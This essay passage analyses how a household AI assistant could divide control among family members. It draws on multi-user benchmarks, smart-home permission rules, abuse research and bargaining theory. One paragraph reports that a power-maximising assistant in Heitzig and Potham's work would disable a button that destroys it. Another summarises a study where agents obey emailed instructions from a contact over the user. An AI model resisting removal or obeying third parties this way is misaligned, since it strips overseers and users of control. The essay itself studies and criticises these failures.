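Families are more likely to talk to an assistant than to use one that pushes boxes, so tests of language models are closer to the products on sale. In their office simulations, Yang, Zhu and colleagues treat every user as a client. The language model should maximise a weighted sum of the users' utilities, much as a couple does in the collective model, but the researchers set the weights in advance.

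Conflict between users made nearly all of the 26 models less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the users' instructions correctly 86% of the time when the instructions were compatible and 62% of the time when they conflicted. Accuracy fell less for newer models, from 94% to 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 94% to 91% for GLM-5.3.

The presence of other people was only part of the difficulty. For the conflicting cases, the researchers also gave four models the highest-ranking user's request on its own. Two models' scores rose, by 6 and 11 percentage points, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by about 7 points. Some instructions may have been hard to carry out even without a conflict.

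The results were clearer when the task was to arrange a meeting. The model had to find a time that suited several people, some of whom revealed their availability only when asked. The best model succeeded in 80% of cases. The researchers then repeated the task with four models, replacing the participants with one organiser who answered from everyone's calendars. The meeting still had to suit all the original participants under the same constraints. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model and on how much the organiser revealed at the start. GPT-5.2 went from 63% to 94% when it received all the information at once.

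This is the best argument in these simulations for having one person speak for a household. If Ana tells the assistant when everyone is free, it has fewer people to keep track of and will probably make fewer mistakes. But the simulated organiser could see every calendar and had no preferences of its own, whereas Ana might forget Ben's dentist appointment or decide that he could move it. The experiment shows that the task is easier for a model once somebody else has combined the family's wishes, and it assumes that person did so faithfully.

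A model's assumptions about who should be in charge can also affect its answers. In another test, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and stated that authority did not depend on titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became 7 points less accurate, while the other three models hardly changed. A family assistant with a similar habit might defer to a parent about a child's bedroom even after the family had agreed to let the child decide.

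Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, studied the opposite of the bystander's problem, in which an agent obeys another person at the user's expense. In one task, a user asks an agent to change a password to a specific new one, and a contact emails to suggest a different password. Across 16 models, agents given an added instruction of this kind failed about 42% of the tasks they had completed without it. The stronger models failed 55%.

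An assistant designed for one client can therefore err by ignoring the other people around it or by doing what they say. In Lia and Dipta's tests, following the other person is always wrong, because the user set the task. That rule would not work for Ana and Ben. If Ana asks the assistant to spend €900 from the joint account on a sofa and Ben writes that €500 is enough, Ben has a legitimate say because the account is also his. A test for households would have to score the assistant on whether it noticed the disagreement and raised it with both of them.

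Few researchers have studied families in this way. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of what goes wrong when an assistant built for one person involves others. It identified 118 risks, of which 31 concerned companies and other organisations and only 6 concerned households and families.

Simulating a family is becoming easier. In *PEMAND* (2026), language models play household members discussing a joint decision. Each member has a role, such as parent or child, along with a personality and background, and one may be the head of the household. A separate model moderates the discussion but does not act as anyone's assistant. Researchers could replace that moderator with an assistant that controls the heating and the joint account, and see who gets their way. They would still need to check the simulated arguments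 against real ones, since a language model playing Ben may give in sooner than Ben would.

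## Who controls shared assistants in real homes

In the simulations, the researchers decided whom the assistant served, but in a real home that depends largely on who set up the account and what that person allows the others to do. Amazon, Google and Apple all offer assistants for shared homes, and each represents the household differently. In their help pages, none of them describes its assistant as maximising empowerment, so this comparison covers only who can do what.

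### The account and its owner

Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), a single account holder accepts the terms "on behalf of yourself and all other persons who use Alexa under your account". Ana could therefore accept them for Ben and their child without asking either.

Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, does not support switching between accounts. Amazon says families can either have every adult upgrade their own account or register all their devices to one primary account and create a profile for each member. For the second option, Amazon suggests choosing the account that already has the most devices and routines, to save the family work. In Ana and Ben's home that would be Ana's, so the person who bought the first devices would have all of them registered to her account.

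Other adults can still have a lot of control. According to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*, an adult the account owner has invited can manage smart-home devices and voice-purchasing settings. Ben could turn up the heating from his own phone, but only if Ana had invited him.

Google Home allows a household to have several Admins, who can add and remove people, see the history of every device and delete the home. Members start with basic controls. An Admin can also give them the "Settings" permission, which allows changes to all devices and automations, and the "Activity" permission, which gives access to camera, lock and presence history. Google recommends Admin access for trusted partners. Two Admins have equal rights and each can remove the other, so after a quarrel, whoever acted first could shut the other out.

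Apple Home has an owner, who invites other people as residents or guests. According to Apple's *Share control of your home*, residents can use every accessory while they are at home. The owner can also give them permission to control accessories from elsewhere, or to add and remove accessories, automations and other users. As a resident, Ben could change the temperature in his study without asking Ana, but he could not add a HomePod speaker, because only the owner can do that.

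The table compares the three systems.

| | Alexa+ | Gemini for Home | Apple Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The account owner | One or more Admins | The owner |
| Who can add people | The account owner | Admins, but only a parent can invite a young child | The owner, or a resident with permission |
| Whose history a request joins | The account that the device uses | The speaker's own, or possibly the device owner's if the system does not recognise the voice | For a guest's music, nobody's taste profile |
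| What members can see | Each other's orders, unless the buyer hides them | Device and presence history, with permission | On the HomeView screen, only their own messages and calendar |
| What a child can do | Use a filtered version without voice purchases | Use basic controls, without either extra permission | No separate role for children |

ChatGPT started with individual accounts. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a parent and a teenager could link their accounts if both agreed. The parent could then set quiet hours or turn off ChatGPT's memory for the teenager. The parent could not read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI might alert the parent to signs of serious danger. The teenager could end the link, and OpenAI would tell the parent.

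### Whose voice and memory count

When an assistant doesn't recognise a voice, it still has to use somebody's account. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, people who have registered their voices on its speakers get their own music service, and everyone else gets the default service of the first person who registered. Google may also store an unrecognised person's requests in the device owner's account, where the owner can view them. A registered user's requests go into that person's own account, and Google usually keeps them for 18 months, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*.

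If Ben never registers his voice, his frequent requests for jazz may end up in Ana's history. An assistant that learned from that history would infer that Ana likes jazz and learn nothing about Ben. Apple avoids part of this problem. When a guest asks a HomePod for music, the music plays from the primary user's account, but Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* says the request does not affect that person's taste profile.

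Registering does not always help either. According to Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?*, people get an individual experience on a device only if their profile belongs to the device's Alexa account. If Ben kept a separate Amazon account, Ana's devices would not adapt to him even if he linked his account to hers. He would have to join her account instead.

Some settings apply to the whole home. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that a home that switches from Google Assistant to Gemini can't switch back. The change applies to everyone in the home and to every compatible device, including any the family buys later. In this case the household acts as a single client, whether or not everyone wanted the change.

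Apple has also had to decide who comes first when several people use one device. Its HomeView screen, announced on 13 October 2026, can recognise up to six people. KSL's *Apple's HomeView brings personalized Siri to smart home* reports that the device prioritises users partly by who touched it last, and that anyone can use the thermostat controls. A screen like this in the hall would give Ben back much of the control he lost with the old dial. But it would not settle what the temperature should be, because if Ana set it to 19 degrees and Ben to 22, the later setting would apply.

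### What children may do

Google gives a young child's account the same basic access as a Member's, with both extra permissions off. This applies to children under 13 or the local age of digital consent, which EU countries set between 13 and 16. Ana and Ben's 14-year-old could therefore count as a child in one country and an ordinary Member in another, where an Admin could give the teenager control over every device.

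Amazon puts more emphasis on supervision. Its children's version of Alexa blocks voice purchases and limits calls to the household and approved contacts. A dashboard lets parents monitor a child's calls and messages and choose which smart-home controls the child can use.

These limits depend partly on voice recognition. A family can put a device permanently in children's mode or let Alexa switch to that mode when it recognises the child's voice. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* warns that the parental controls do not apply if Alexa fails to recognise the child on an ordinary device. Alexa allows voice purchases by default, so the child could then place an order unless the parents had turned purchases off or set a confirmation code.

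Other relatives may not fit. An Amazon Family, which lets households share orders and Prime benefits, can include up to two adults, four teenagers and four children. If Ben's mother moved in, the family would have to leave out one of the three adults.

### The person who installs the system

*Who's In Control?* (Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner, 2019) examined how people behave in shared smart homes, which permissions do not show. The study interviewed 18 people who lived in such homes and also asked them short questions during their daily lives. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Parents and children negotiated over how to use them. Few participants raised privacy concerns about the people they lived with, but most participants had brought the devices home themselves, so this finding comes mainly from people in Ana's position.

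To test whether better controls would help, Eric Zeng and Roesner (2019) built an app that could restrict a device to people who were at home, require supervision for some users, and notify the household when somebody changed a setting. Seven households tried it for a month. Participants often saw little need for the restrictions because they trusted one another. This is a reason not to burden every family with elaborate permissions, but households that agree to a month-long study are unlikely to include many people who distrust each other.

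Both studies predate household assistants that can plan, shop and remember conversations. The review by Chen and colleagues suggests that researchers have been slow to study families with these newer assistants.

In abusive relationships, the installer's advantages can be dangerous. Nellie Bowles (2018) reported in the *New York Times* on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders, who described abusers using internet-connected thermostats, lights and locks to frighten or control their partners. In *A Stalker's Paradise*, Diana Freed and colleagues (2018) studied abuse through phones, online accounts and other devices, with 89 participants who included survivors and professionals who supported them. They found that abusers often needed no technical skill, because many used ordinary features of accounts they could already open.

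Better security against strangers does not help against an abuser whom the system recognises as a legitimate user. Google and Apple both let people remove themselves from a shared home without anyone's approval. But Apple warns that someone the owner removes from its Home app may still be able to control some devices through the manufacturers' apps. A family that separates may therefore need to update access in those apps as well.

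### Does the set-up shift influence?

These findings suggest that an assistant's set-up could act as a distribution factor, shifting influence within the household while tastes, prices and the budget stay the same. Suppose two couples paid the same amount for the same thermostat, locks and subscription, but the wife has the administrator rights in one home and the husband has them in the other. If those rights affect influence, the couples might later make different decisions about holidays or the car.

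Under Google's rules, when someone leaves a home, the others lose access to the thermostats, alarms, locks and cameras that this person set up. They could presumably set the devices up again, but until then they would have to manage without the app.

In the earlier bargaining example, Ana got 40 units of utility and Ben got 60, with threat points of 20 and 40. If losing access to the devices would make an uncooperative marriage 6 units worse for Ben, his threat point falls to 34. Ana then gets 43 units and Ben gets 57, even if she never leaves the app or mentions that she could.

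This result assumes no commitment. With limited commitment, the couple's old agreement stands because Ben still prefers 60 units to 34. So the set-up may matter most in couples who have little to lose by falling out or are still deciding how to share things.

The field evidence is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Geeng and Roesner found that installers had more control over the devices, but the partner who already made most of the decisions may have been the one who bought and installed them. Installing devices can also be a chore. If Ana spends her Sunday reconnecting the lights while Ben reads, she may have administrator rights more because she was willing to do the work than because she has influence in the household.

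The person in charge can even give up some control over money. Under Amazon's rules, the Organizer of an Amazon Family shares a payment method with the other adult, who doesn't have to share one in return. If Ana is the Organizer, she decides who belongs to the group, but Ben can shop with her card, so it's hard to predict whose influence would grow overall.

A set-up also doesn't qualify as a distribution factor if it changes prices or preferences. If Ben has to message Ana whenever he is cold, keeping the study warm takes him more time and effort than before. That works like a rise in price, so a colder study would not prove that he had lost influence over the couple's other decisions. Amazon can base its "Buy Again" recommendations on the orders that family members share, so Ben's preferences might change too, and he may start buying Ana's brand of coffee because he keeps seeing it. The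 cleanest evidence would come from decisions that don't involve the assistant, such as how much the couple spends on each partner's hobbies.

### What a causal test would need

Researchers would have to assign administrator rights at random to separate the effect of the set-up from the effect of who chose it, which none of the studies described above did. They could recruit couples in which both partners were willing to take charge, give every couple the same devices and draw lots. A third group, in which both partners were administrators, would show whether sharing the rights avoids the problem. Researchers would also have to screen out couples where one partner might use the rights to harm the other, and let anyone end the arrangement.

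The trial would need to measure household decisions as well as record who used the app. Heating is a simple place to start, because Google can keep thermostat history for up to two years. Researchers could ask each partner privately for their ideal temperature, then see where the actual temperature falls between the two. Suppose Ana's ideal is 19 degrees and Ben's is 22. If the living room averages 20.1 degrees when Ana is the administrator and 20.8 when Ben is, Ana's wishes have a weight of 0.63 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

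That comparison would show who controls the heating, but the extra effort Ben faces could explain part of the difference. Researchers would also need to measure spending and ask both partners whether they could change a decision if they wanted to.

If the researchers also give some couples a small cash grant, they can check for distribution-factor proportionality. Suppose, as in the earlier budget example, that a grant to Ana reduces Ben's spending on himself by three times as much as it raises spending on the child. Administrator rights that raise spending on the child by €3 should then reduce Ben's spending on himself by about €9. A very different ratio would suggest that the assistant was changing tastes or costs as well as influence.

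The effects might well be small, so the trial would have to be large. Detecting an effect half the size takes four times as many households. The Kenyan trial needed 762 households to detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, so a trial with a similar design would need about 4,800 to detect a tenth of a standard deviation.

### What members can find out about each other

An assistant can reduce a person's privacy without taking away any control. When someone adjusts a connected thermostat by hand, Alexa may receive the new temperature, and Amazon offers a usage history that it says can help customers understand how household members use their devices. If Ben got his dial back, he could warm the study again, but Ana might still be able to see that he had turned it up at eleven every morning.

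The person in charge can often see more than the others. A Google Admin can look up camera, lock and presence history, but a Member needs the Activity permission to do so. Ana could therefore see when Ben left the house even if he could not see when she left. The owner of a shared speaker may also be able to read requests from people whose voices the speaker did not recognise, such as a teenager asking about contraception.

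Members of an Amazon Family can see each other's orders unless the buyer hides an order or turns off sharing. Someone who joins by invitation sees only what the others buy afterwards, but someone who switches from a shared account profile can see the Organizer's full order history. So the person in charge sometimes has less privacy than the others. If Ben switched from a profile on Ana's account, he could see years of her orders, while she might see only his new ones.

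Amazon lets people mark individual orders as private, and it does not share gift orders. Hiding individual orders this way is more discreet than turning off sharing altogether, which gives little protection if it attracts attention. If Ben had shared his orders for years and stopped just before he saw a lawyer, Ana might ask why.

Spoken answers can bypass such settings. Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid's birthday* warns that anyone in the room can ask a shared device for the order history. It recommends turning off announcements of product names and setting up voice profiles. Anyone who uses the family's devices may also have access to the notes that people ask Alexa+ to remember. Ana might save the code for a safe without realising that the child could ask for it.

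Cameras make it easier to follow people's movements. Android Authority describes an example Google gave for a May 2026 update to Gemini for Home. A family can save the name of its nanny, Alice, and later ask when she came home, and Gemini may search the camera history for her face. Google lets household managers restrict such searches to users whose voices it recognises. This stops a visitor from asking about Alice, but her employers can still ask. She is a bystander whom the assistant answers questions about, and a teenager whose parents ask the same question is in much the same position.

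A shared device can limit who sees personal content. Apple's HomeView shows it only if the device recognises the person and their iPhone or iPad is nearby and recently unlocked, according to FutureFive's *Apple launches HomeView smart home screen with Siri AI* (2026). Ana can therefore put the family's shared albums on the kitchen screen without showing her messages to other people in the kitchen.

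Visibility can also affect behaviour on its own, as the experiments on hidden income suggest. This complicates a trial of administrator rights, because a new administrator can usually control more and see more. Researchers could use Google's two permissions to separate these effects by making one partner the Admin in every home and randomly assigning the other Activity, Settings, both or neither. If the couple's spending changed when the second partner received only Activity, the cause would be what that partner could now see, because Activity gives no extra control over the devices.

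## How an assistant could weigh family members

A trial of administrator rights could measure how far an assistant shifts influence between Ana and Ben, but the designer would still need a rule for comparing one person's gain in control with another's loss to decide which shifts the assistant should allow. The obvious rules give different answers even when the family shares control of only a few lamps.

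### One choice under five rules

Suppose Ana and Ben each have one lamp with an on/off switch, which gives each of them 1 bit of control. The assistant can rearrange the lighting in three ways. Option X gives Ben five lamps and Ana none. Option Y leaves Ana her lamp and gives Ben three. Option Z gives each of them one lamp that can be off, dim or bright, or log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of control each. Switching from any option to another makes one partner worse off, so all three are Pareto-efficient and the assistant can't choose between them on efficiency alone.

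| Rule | Start (1, 1) | X (0, 5) | Y (1, 3) | Z (1.58, 1.58) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1.585 + 1.585 = 3.17 | X |
| Sum, with nobody below the start | 2 | Ana falls below 1 | 4 | 3.17 | Y |
| Control of the worst-off member | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | Z |
| Product of gains | 0 × 0 = 0 | Ana loses | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0.585 × 0.585 = 0.34 | Z |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 on Ana | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 | 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 | 1.58 | Z |

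The plain sum gives a bit the same weight whoever has it. That can work well if the partners gain about equally often. If the assistant faced many choices like this one and each partner got the five lamps half the time, each would have 2.5 bits on average, compared with 1.58 under Z. But if new devices always go to the partner with the app, the gains never even out.

The condition that nobody may fall below their starting level suits a household that is adding devices, since no one can complain that the assistant made them worse off. But Ben could still receive every new lamp, and the condition would block a change that took a hundredth of a bit from Ana and gave Ben ten bits.

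An assistant that maximises the control of the worst-off member will not take away Ana's last switch for Ben's convenience. But it would also choose 1.6 bits of control for each of them over 1.58 for Ana and 10 for Ben.

Multiplying the partners' gains is Nash bargaining with the starting point as the threat point. Its main attraction is that the units don't matter. If we decided that one of Ana's bits was worth three of Ben's, all her gains would triple and Z would still have the highest product. With the plain sum, the same decision would change the choice from X to Z. But Y has the same product as doing nothing, even though it gives Ben two more bits and leaves Ana no worse off.

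Two of these rules depend on where the partners start. Suppose the assistant took away Ana's switch last month, so she now has 0 bits and Ben has 1. X no longer makes her worse off, so the sum with a no-loss condition now selects X. The product of gains is 0 for X, 2 for Y and 0.93 for Z, so that rule now selects Y instead of Z. A loss that the assistant caused earlier would therefore put Ana at a disadvantage in later decisions. The designer could avoid this by using everyone's control before installation as the starting point, but that would preserve any existing inequality.

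A weighted sum lets the designer choose the balance directly, but a small change in the weight can change the result. The assistant chooses X if Ana's weight is below 0.67, Y if it is between 0.67 and 0.71, and Z if it is higher. At a weight of 0.8 it chooses Z, the equal option, although that weight may look like favouritism towards Ana. If the assistant could also give Ana five lamps and Ben none, it would do so at the same weight.

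### Protecting the last choice

Heitzig and Potham derive another rule from a list of axioms. Under one axiom, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. They measure power by the goals a person can attain, not by information. But if someone can attain any one of n goals for certain, their power is log2 n bits by either measure, so we can apply the rule to the lamps by treating each combination of settings as a goal.

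In a simple version of the rule, each person with n options adds 1/n to a total, and the assistant tries to keep that total low. The total starts at 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. X gives 1 + 1/32, or about 1.03. Y gives 1/2 + 1/8, about 0.63, and Z gives 1/3 + 1/3, about 0.67. The assistant chooses Y and ranks doing nothing above X. However many extra lamps Ben got, X would still be worse than doing nothing, because Ana would have only one option, which adds 1 by itself.

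The general formula is

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

I is each person's power in bits, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. The simple version uses ξ = 1. With ξ = 2, each person adds 1/n², and the totals are 0.27 for Y and 0.22 for Z, so the assistant chooses Z. The choice switches from Y to Z at about ξ = 1.36. The axioms require only that ξ be positive, so the designer decides between Y and Z by choosing ξ.

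The rule is less strict among people with many options. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, if ξ is 1 and Ana and Ben have the same large number of options, giving Ben two more makes up for taking one from Ana. If Ben already has twice as many as Ana, he must get five more to make up for her loss.

Even someone's last choice is not completely safe. Heitzig and Potham have the assistant choose at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, because their measure may miss something important. With the settings from the 2025 experiment, an assistant making the lamp decision once would have about a 57% chance of choosing Y, about a 40% chance of choosing Z and almost a 4% chance of choosing X. A designer who wanted to rule out X would have to add a separate constraint. The experiment included only one simulated person, so it can't show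 how well the rule divides control.

### Copying the family's own weights

A designer who doesn't want to choose the weights could copy the ones the family already uses. Ana and Ben may have reached their arrangement through years of compromise. Perhaps Ben usually decides about the house because Ana decides about holidays, and an assistant that gave them equal control over the lamps would upset a balance that suits them both.

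But the arrangement may also reflect Ben's higher salary or Ana's fear of an argument. Suppose Ana's weight is 0.25, as in the earlier budget example. X then scores 3.75, Y 2.5 and Z 1.58, so the assistant takes her only switch. If it later re-estimates the weights from what each partner does around the house, it will see her do less and may reduce her weight again. Copying the weights could therefore increase the inequality as well as preserve it.

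It would also be hard to do accurately. Household spending rarely reveals how much influence each partner has, partly because one partner's generosity can look like the other's influence. A Pareto weight also applies to utility on a particular scale, while the assistant is adding up bits. Even if Ana's weight in decisions about money were 0.25, that would not mean her light switch should count a third as much as Ben's.

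Equal weights, which Yang and colleagues used in their joint objective, avoid the problem of estimation but still require a judgement.

### Weights that change over time

Even if Ana and Ben agreed on weights, keeping the weights fixed might not be efficient. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when people have the same beliefs, an efficient plan for acting on their behalf maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that this no longer holds when people's beliefs differ.

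In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake and 20 from half, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

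The general result is that the robot should multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, but Ana thinks energy prices have an 80% chance of rising in any given year, while Ben thinks the chance is 40%. After one rise, the weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so Ana has two-thirds of the total. After a second rise, she has four-fifths. If prices had not risen in either year, she would have had one-tenth. An assistant that treated bits as utility would therefore choose X at the outset and Z after two rises, even though energy prices have nothing to do with who needs a lamp.

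This plan is efficient only by the partners' own forecasts. Alice and Bob expect 54 units between them, but the robot can deliver at most 40, and under the bet it always delivers 30. They agree to the bet because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Such a bet may be acceptable for a cake, but in a family it would gradually transfer control to whoever forecasts better. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have finished trying to persuade each other.

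Spouses' weights seem to change for a different reason. *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues, 2023) used two decades of data on married couples in the United States to test how firmly spouses keep to their agreements. After an unexpected rise in one spouse's wage, that spouse tended to work less and the other more, and wage changes from earlier years still had an effect. This pattern fits limited commitment, in which couples renegotiate only when one partner would otherwise leave. The paper rejected both full commitment and no commitment for the sample as a whole, although many couples behaved as if fully committed.

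The weights depend on past events both in Critch and Russell's model and under limited commitment. In Critch and Russell's model, the principals agree in advance to let the weights change because each expects to benefit. Under limited commitment, the weights change because one partner can no longer be relied on to accept the old agreement, which can happen even when the partners have the same beliefs.

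An assistant would probably face both. Suppose Ben has been right about energy prices for two years, so Ana's weight is 0.1 and the assistant is about to choose X. If Ana can remove the assistant and get her lamp back, she will not accept less than 1 bit. The assistant must then raise her weight to about two-thirds so that it can choose Y. Under limited commitment, she would keep that weight afterwards.

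Ana has this protection only if she can remove the assistant. Heitzig and Potham find that an assistant with their objective would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. In a family, disabling the button would also take away Ana's best reply to an unfair division. The designer should therefore make sure the assistant cannot prevent its own removal.

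### Exaggerated wishes

One advantage of measuring control is that nobody has to tell the assistant what they want. But to set a single temperature for the living room, the assistant needs to know what each partner prefers, and they may have reasons to mislead it.

Suppose the assistant asks for each partner's ideal temperature and takes the average. Ana's is 19 degrees and Ben's is 22, so honest answers give 20.5. If Ben says 25 instead, the average is 22, which is what he wants. Ana can respond by saying 16 to bring it back to 20.5. If the dial runs from 15 to 25 degrees, Ana will end up saying 15 and Ben 25, and the assistant will set the room to 20. Neither of them will be very uncomfortable, but the assistant will have learned almost nothing about what they like.

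*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows how general this problem is for an assistant that learns from several people's behaviour and then acts for all of them. It uses a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that, if people could have any preferences at all, the assistant can't remove the incentive to mislead it unless it considers only two outcomes, lets one person choose, or draws lots between methods of these kinds. The assistant also can't rely on being too hard to mislead, because a computer can quickly work out the most effective false behaviour against a common learning method.

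There are exceptions for restricted preferences. If everyone has one ideal temperature and likes the room less the further it is from that ideal, the assistant can use the median. Suppose the 14-year-old's ideal is 21 degrees. The median of 19, 21 and 22 is 21, and it stays at 21 if Ben says 25. He could move it only by naming a temperature below 21, which would make the room colder. The options in many family decisions, such as where to go on holiday, can't be arranged along a single scale.

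Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from choices that have consequences for the person who makes them. If Ben has the dial for a week and sets it to 25 degrees to influence the assistant, he has to sit in a hot room. For a vote among three people with three options, they calculate that a third of the possible preferences are open to manipulation when voting has no direct consequences for the voter. The fraction falls to a ninth when those consequences matter as much to the voter as the group's decision.

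This method requires everyone to have a turn at the controls, so the assistant could not use it to learn from someone who no longer had access to them. Behaviour can also mislead the assistant even when nobody is lying. For example, if Ben turns the heating down because he worries about the bill, the assistant may conclude that he likes the cold.

### Comparing one person's bits with another's

Even if everyone answered honestly, the assistant would still have to compare how strongly different people feel. An earlier paper with the same title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), assumes that each person's utilities for all the available actions add up to 1. This puts everyone's utilities on a common scale and stops anyone from gaining extra influence by claiming to care enormously about everything, but it doesn't ensure that the comparison is fair. Suppose Ana cares about only one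 of ten possible actions and Ben cares equally about all ten. Ana's favourite then counts as 1 for her and 0.1 for Ben, however strongly he feels about it.

Counting attainable goals avoids the need for people to report their utilities, but a bit of power can be worth more to one person than to another. A switch for the bedside lamp may matter little to Ana and a great deal to someone who can't get out of bed. People also differ in how well they can use their options. Heitzig and Potham account for this by modelling human mistakes, so extra options can reduce a person's power in their measure.

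Suppose that when Ben tries to choose a combination of lamps, the one he wants is seven times as likely as any other single combination. With two combinations he gets the right one 87.5% of the time, and with 32 he gets it 18% of the time. With the paper's preferred setting and no penalty for delay, the formula squares the probability of success for each combination, adds the squares and takes the logarithm. Two combinations then give Ben 0.61 bits, eight give him 1 bit, and 32 give him only 0.12. Six combinations would give him the most power. Taking Ana's lamp so that Ben has five would leave both of them with less power than before.

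Heitzig and Potham also suggest that an assistant could learn which goals a person is likely to have and give those goals more weight. The assistant could then distinguish an important switch from a trivial one. But if it learned these goals from what people said or did, they would again have a reason to exaggerate.

### Leaving the decision to the family

The assistant could avoid weighing Ana and Ben by serving each separately, with an account, a memory and perhaps a separate assistant for each. This works for bedside lamps and private calendars. But the living room can have only one temperature, and two assistants that kept changing it would leave the decision to whichever acted last. Each would also treat the other partner as a bystander. Critch and Russell suggest that a family might prefer to control a team of domestic robots jointly instead of having one robot for each member, provided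 the robots divide their help well enough.

Alternatively, the assistant could act only when everyone agrees. Ana would then reject X. Both partners would prefer Z to the current arrangement, which gives each of them 1 bit, but Ben would like Y even more and might hold out for it. The current arrangement continues until they agree, which gives an advantage to the partner who minds the delay less. The assistant therefore does not make the decision neutral by staying out of it.

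Agreement can also be a poor guide to what people want. In the Nigerian experiment on household goods, wives often left decisions to their husbands even when this was costly. Ana might say yes in front of Ben to avoid an argument, but answer differently if an assistant asked her privately.

It makes sense for the assistant to consult other family members mainly when a change would transfer control or be hard to reverse, because nobody wants to discuss every lamp. Heitzig and Potham analyse a similar question for one person whose commands may be mistakes. With a 10% chance of a mistake at each step and a small penalty for waiting, their assistant has the person confirm a command once before carrying it out. In a household, a second person could give the confirmation, so if Ana asked the assistant to remove the dial in the hall, it would check with Ben first.

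### Children and adults who need care

A 14-year-old can't credibly threaten to leave home, and an adult with advanced dementia may be unable to follow a negotiation. If a household divides its resources by bargaining, these members get only what the others choose to give them. An assistant can still count them, because it can estimate their control without asking them to bargain, but its designer must first decide what counting them means.

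Collective models usually include children through their parents. Cherchye and colleagues explain that economists treat spending on children as a public good for the adults, so it reflects the children's welfare indirectly. In the earlier budget example, spending on Ana and Ben's child rises from €2,222 to €2,400 when Ana gains influence, although the child's needs have not changed. An assistant built on this model would buy what the parents wanted for the child. That might work well for food and school shoes, but the assistant would have no way to object if both parents preferred piano lessons and the child wanted a skateboard, or if the parents asked to read the child's messages.

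Other economists estimate what children receive. In *Children's Resources in Collective Households*, Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur (2013) model children as having their own share of household resources, and so estimated the high rates of child poverty in Malawi. Lechene, Pendakur and Wolf (2022) simplified the method, extended it to single-parent and other complex households, and applied it to 12 countries. They rejected the assumption that household members share equally.

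A family assistant could use this idea to protect a minimum amount of spending on the 14-year-old, for instance by warning the parents before they cut sports fees to pay for a sofa. But the 14-year-old could receive that share of resources and still have no say in decisions, because the parents could choose every purchase.

Cherchye and colleagues add that economists can in principle model children as decision makers too. Suppose we give the child a weight of 0.2 and each parent 0.4, and the child values the spending as Ben does. The family then spends €2,545 on the child and €727 on each parent, compared with €2,400 and €800 when only the parents count. The change is modest because the parents' utilities already include their concern for the child, who now counts both directly and through them.

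Parents' concern for a child doesn't give the child control in the same way. Ana and Ben may want the child to be warm, but the child still can't turn up the heating unless somebody gives them access. Leaving the child out therefore matters more for an assistant that maximises family members' control than for one that plans a budget.

Heitzig and Potham's rule counts everyone equally, so the 14-year-old would have the same standing as a parent. But adding a third person weakens the protection of each person's last choice, which a designer who tested the rule only on couples might not notice. Suppose Ana, Ben and the child each start with 1 bit. With ξ = 1, the total that the assistant tries to reduce is 1.5. If the child drops to 0 bits and each parent rises to 3, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the assistant would count this as an improvement. ξ would have to be at least log2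 3, or about 1.58, to rule out such a trade however much the parents gained.

An assistant can give a 14-year-old equal standing and still limit what the child may do. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to withhold something that would increase a person's power now if it would probably lead to a greater loss later, though they offer this as a hypothesis, not a formal result. Under that reasoning, the assistant might let the child control a bedroom heater but not the joint account, and it would have a reason to relax the limit as the child learned to manage money. This approach also leaves the assistant to judge what the child can handle, which Ana and Ben may reasonably want to decide themselves.

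The best approach for a 14-year-old may depend on the decision. The child could control the lamps and heating in one bedroom and vote on the living-room temperature, while the parents kept control of the account and the assistant protected some spending on the child. This would give the child a real say where mistakes do little harm, without treating them as a third account holder.

Adults who need care are a harder case. Suppose Ben's mother, who has dementia, moves in and can use only half a bit of control, whatever the assistant does. An assistant that maximized a plain sum would direct almost all new devices to other people, because she adds so little to the total. An assistant that considered only the worst-off member would find Y and Z equally good, because she has half a bit in both. It would need to consider the next-worst-off member to choose Z. The argument for limiting a child's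 control now to increase it later may not apply to her, because her abilities are likely to decline. Wishes she expressed while she could still manage her own affairs may be a better guide, but the family would have to give the assistant a record of them.
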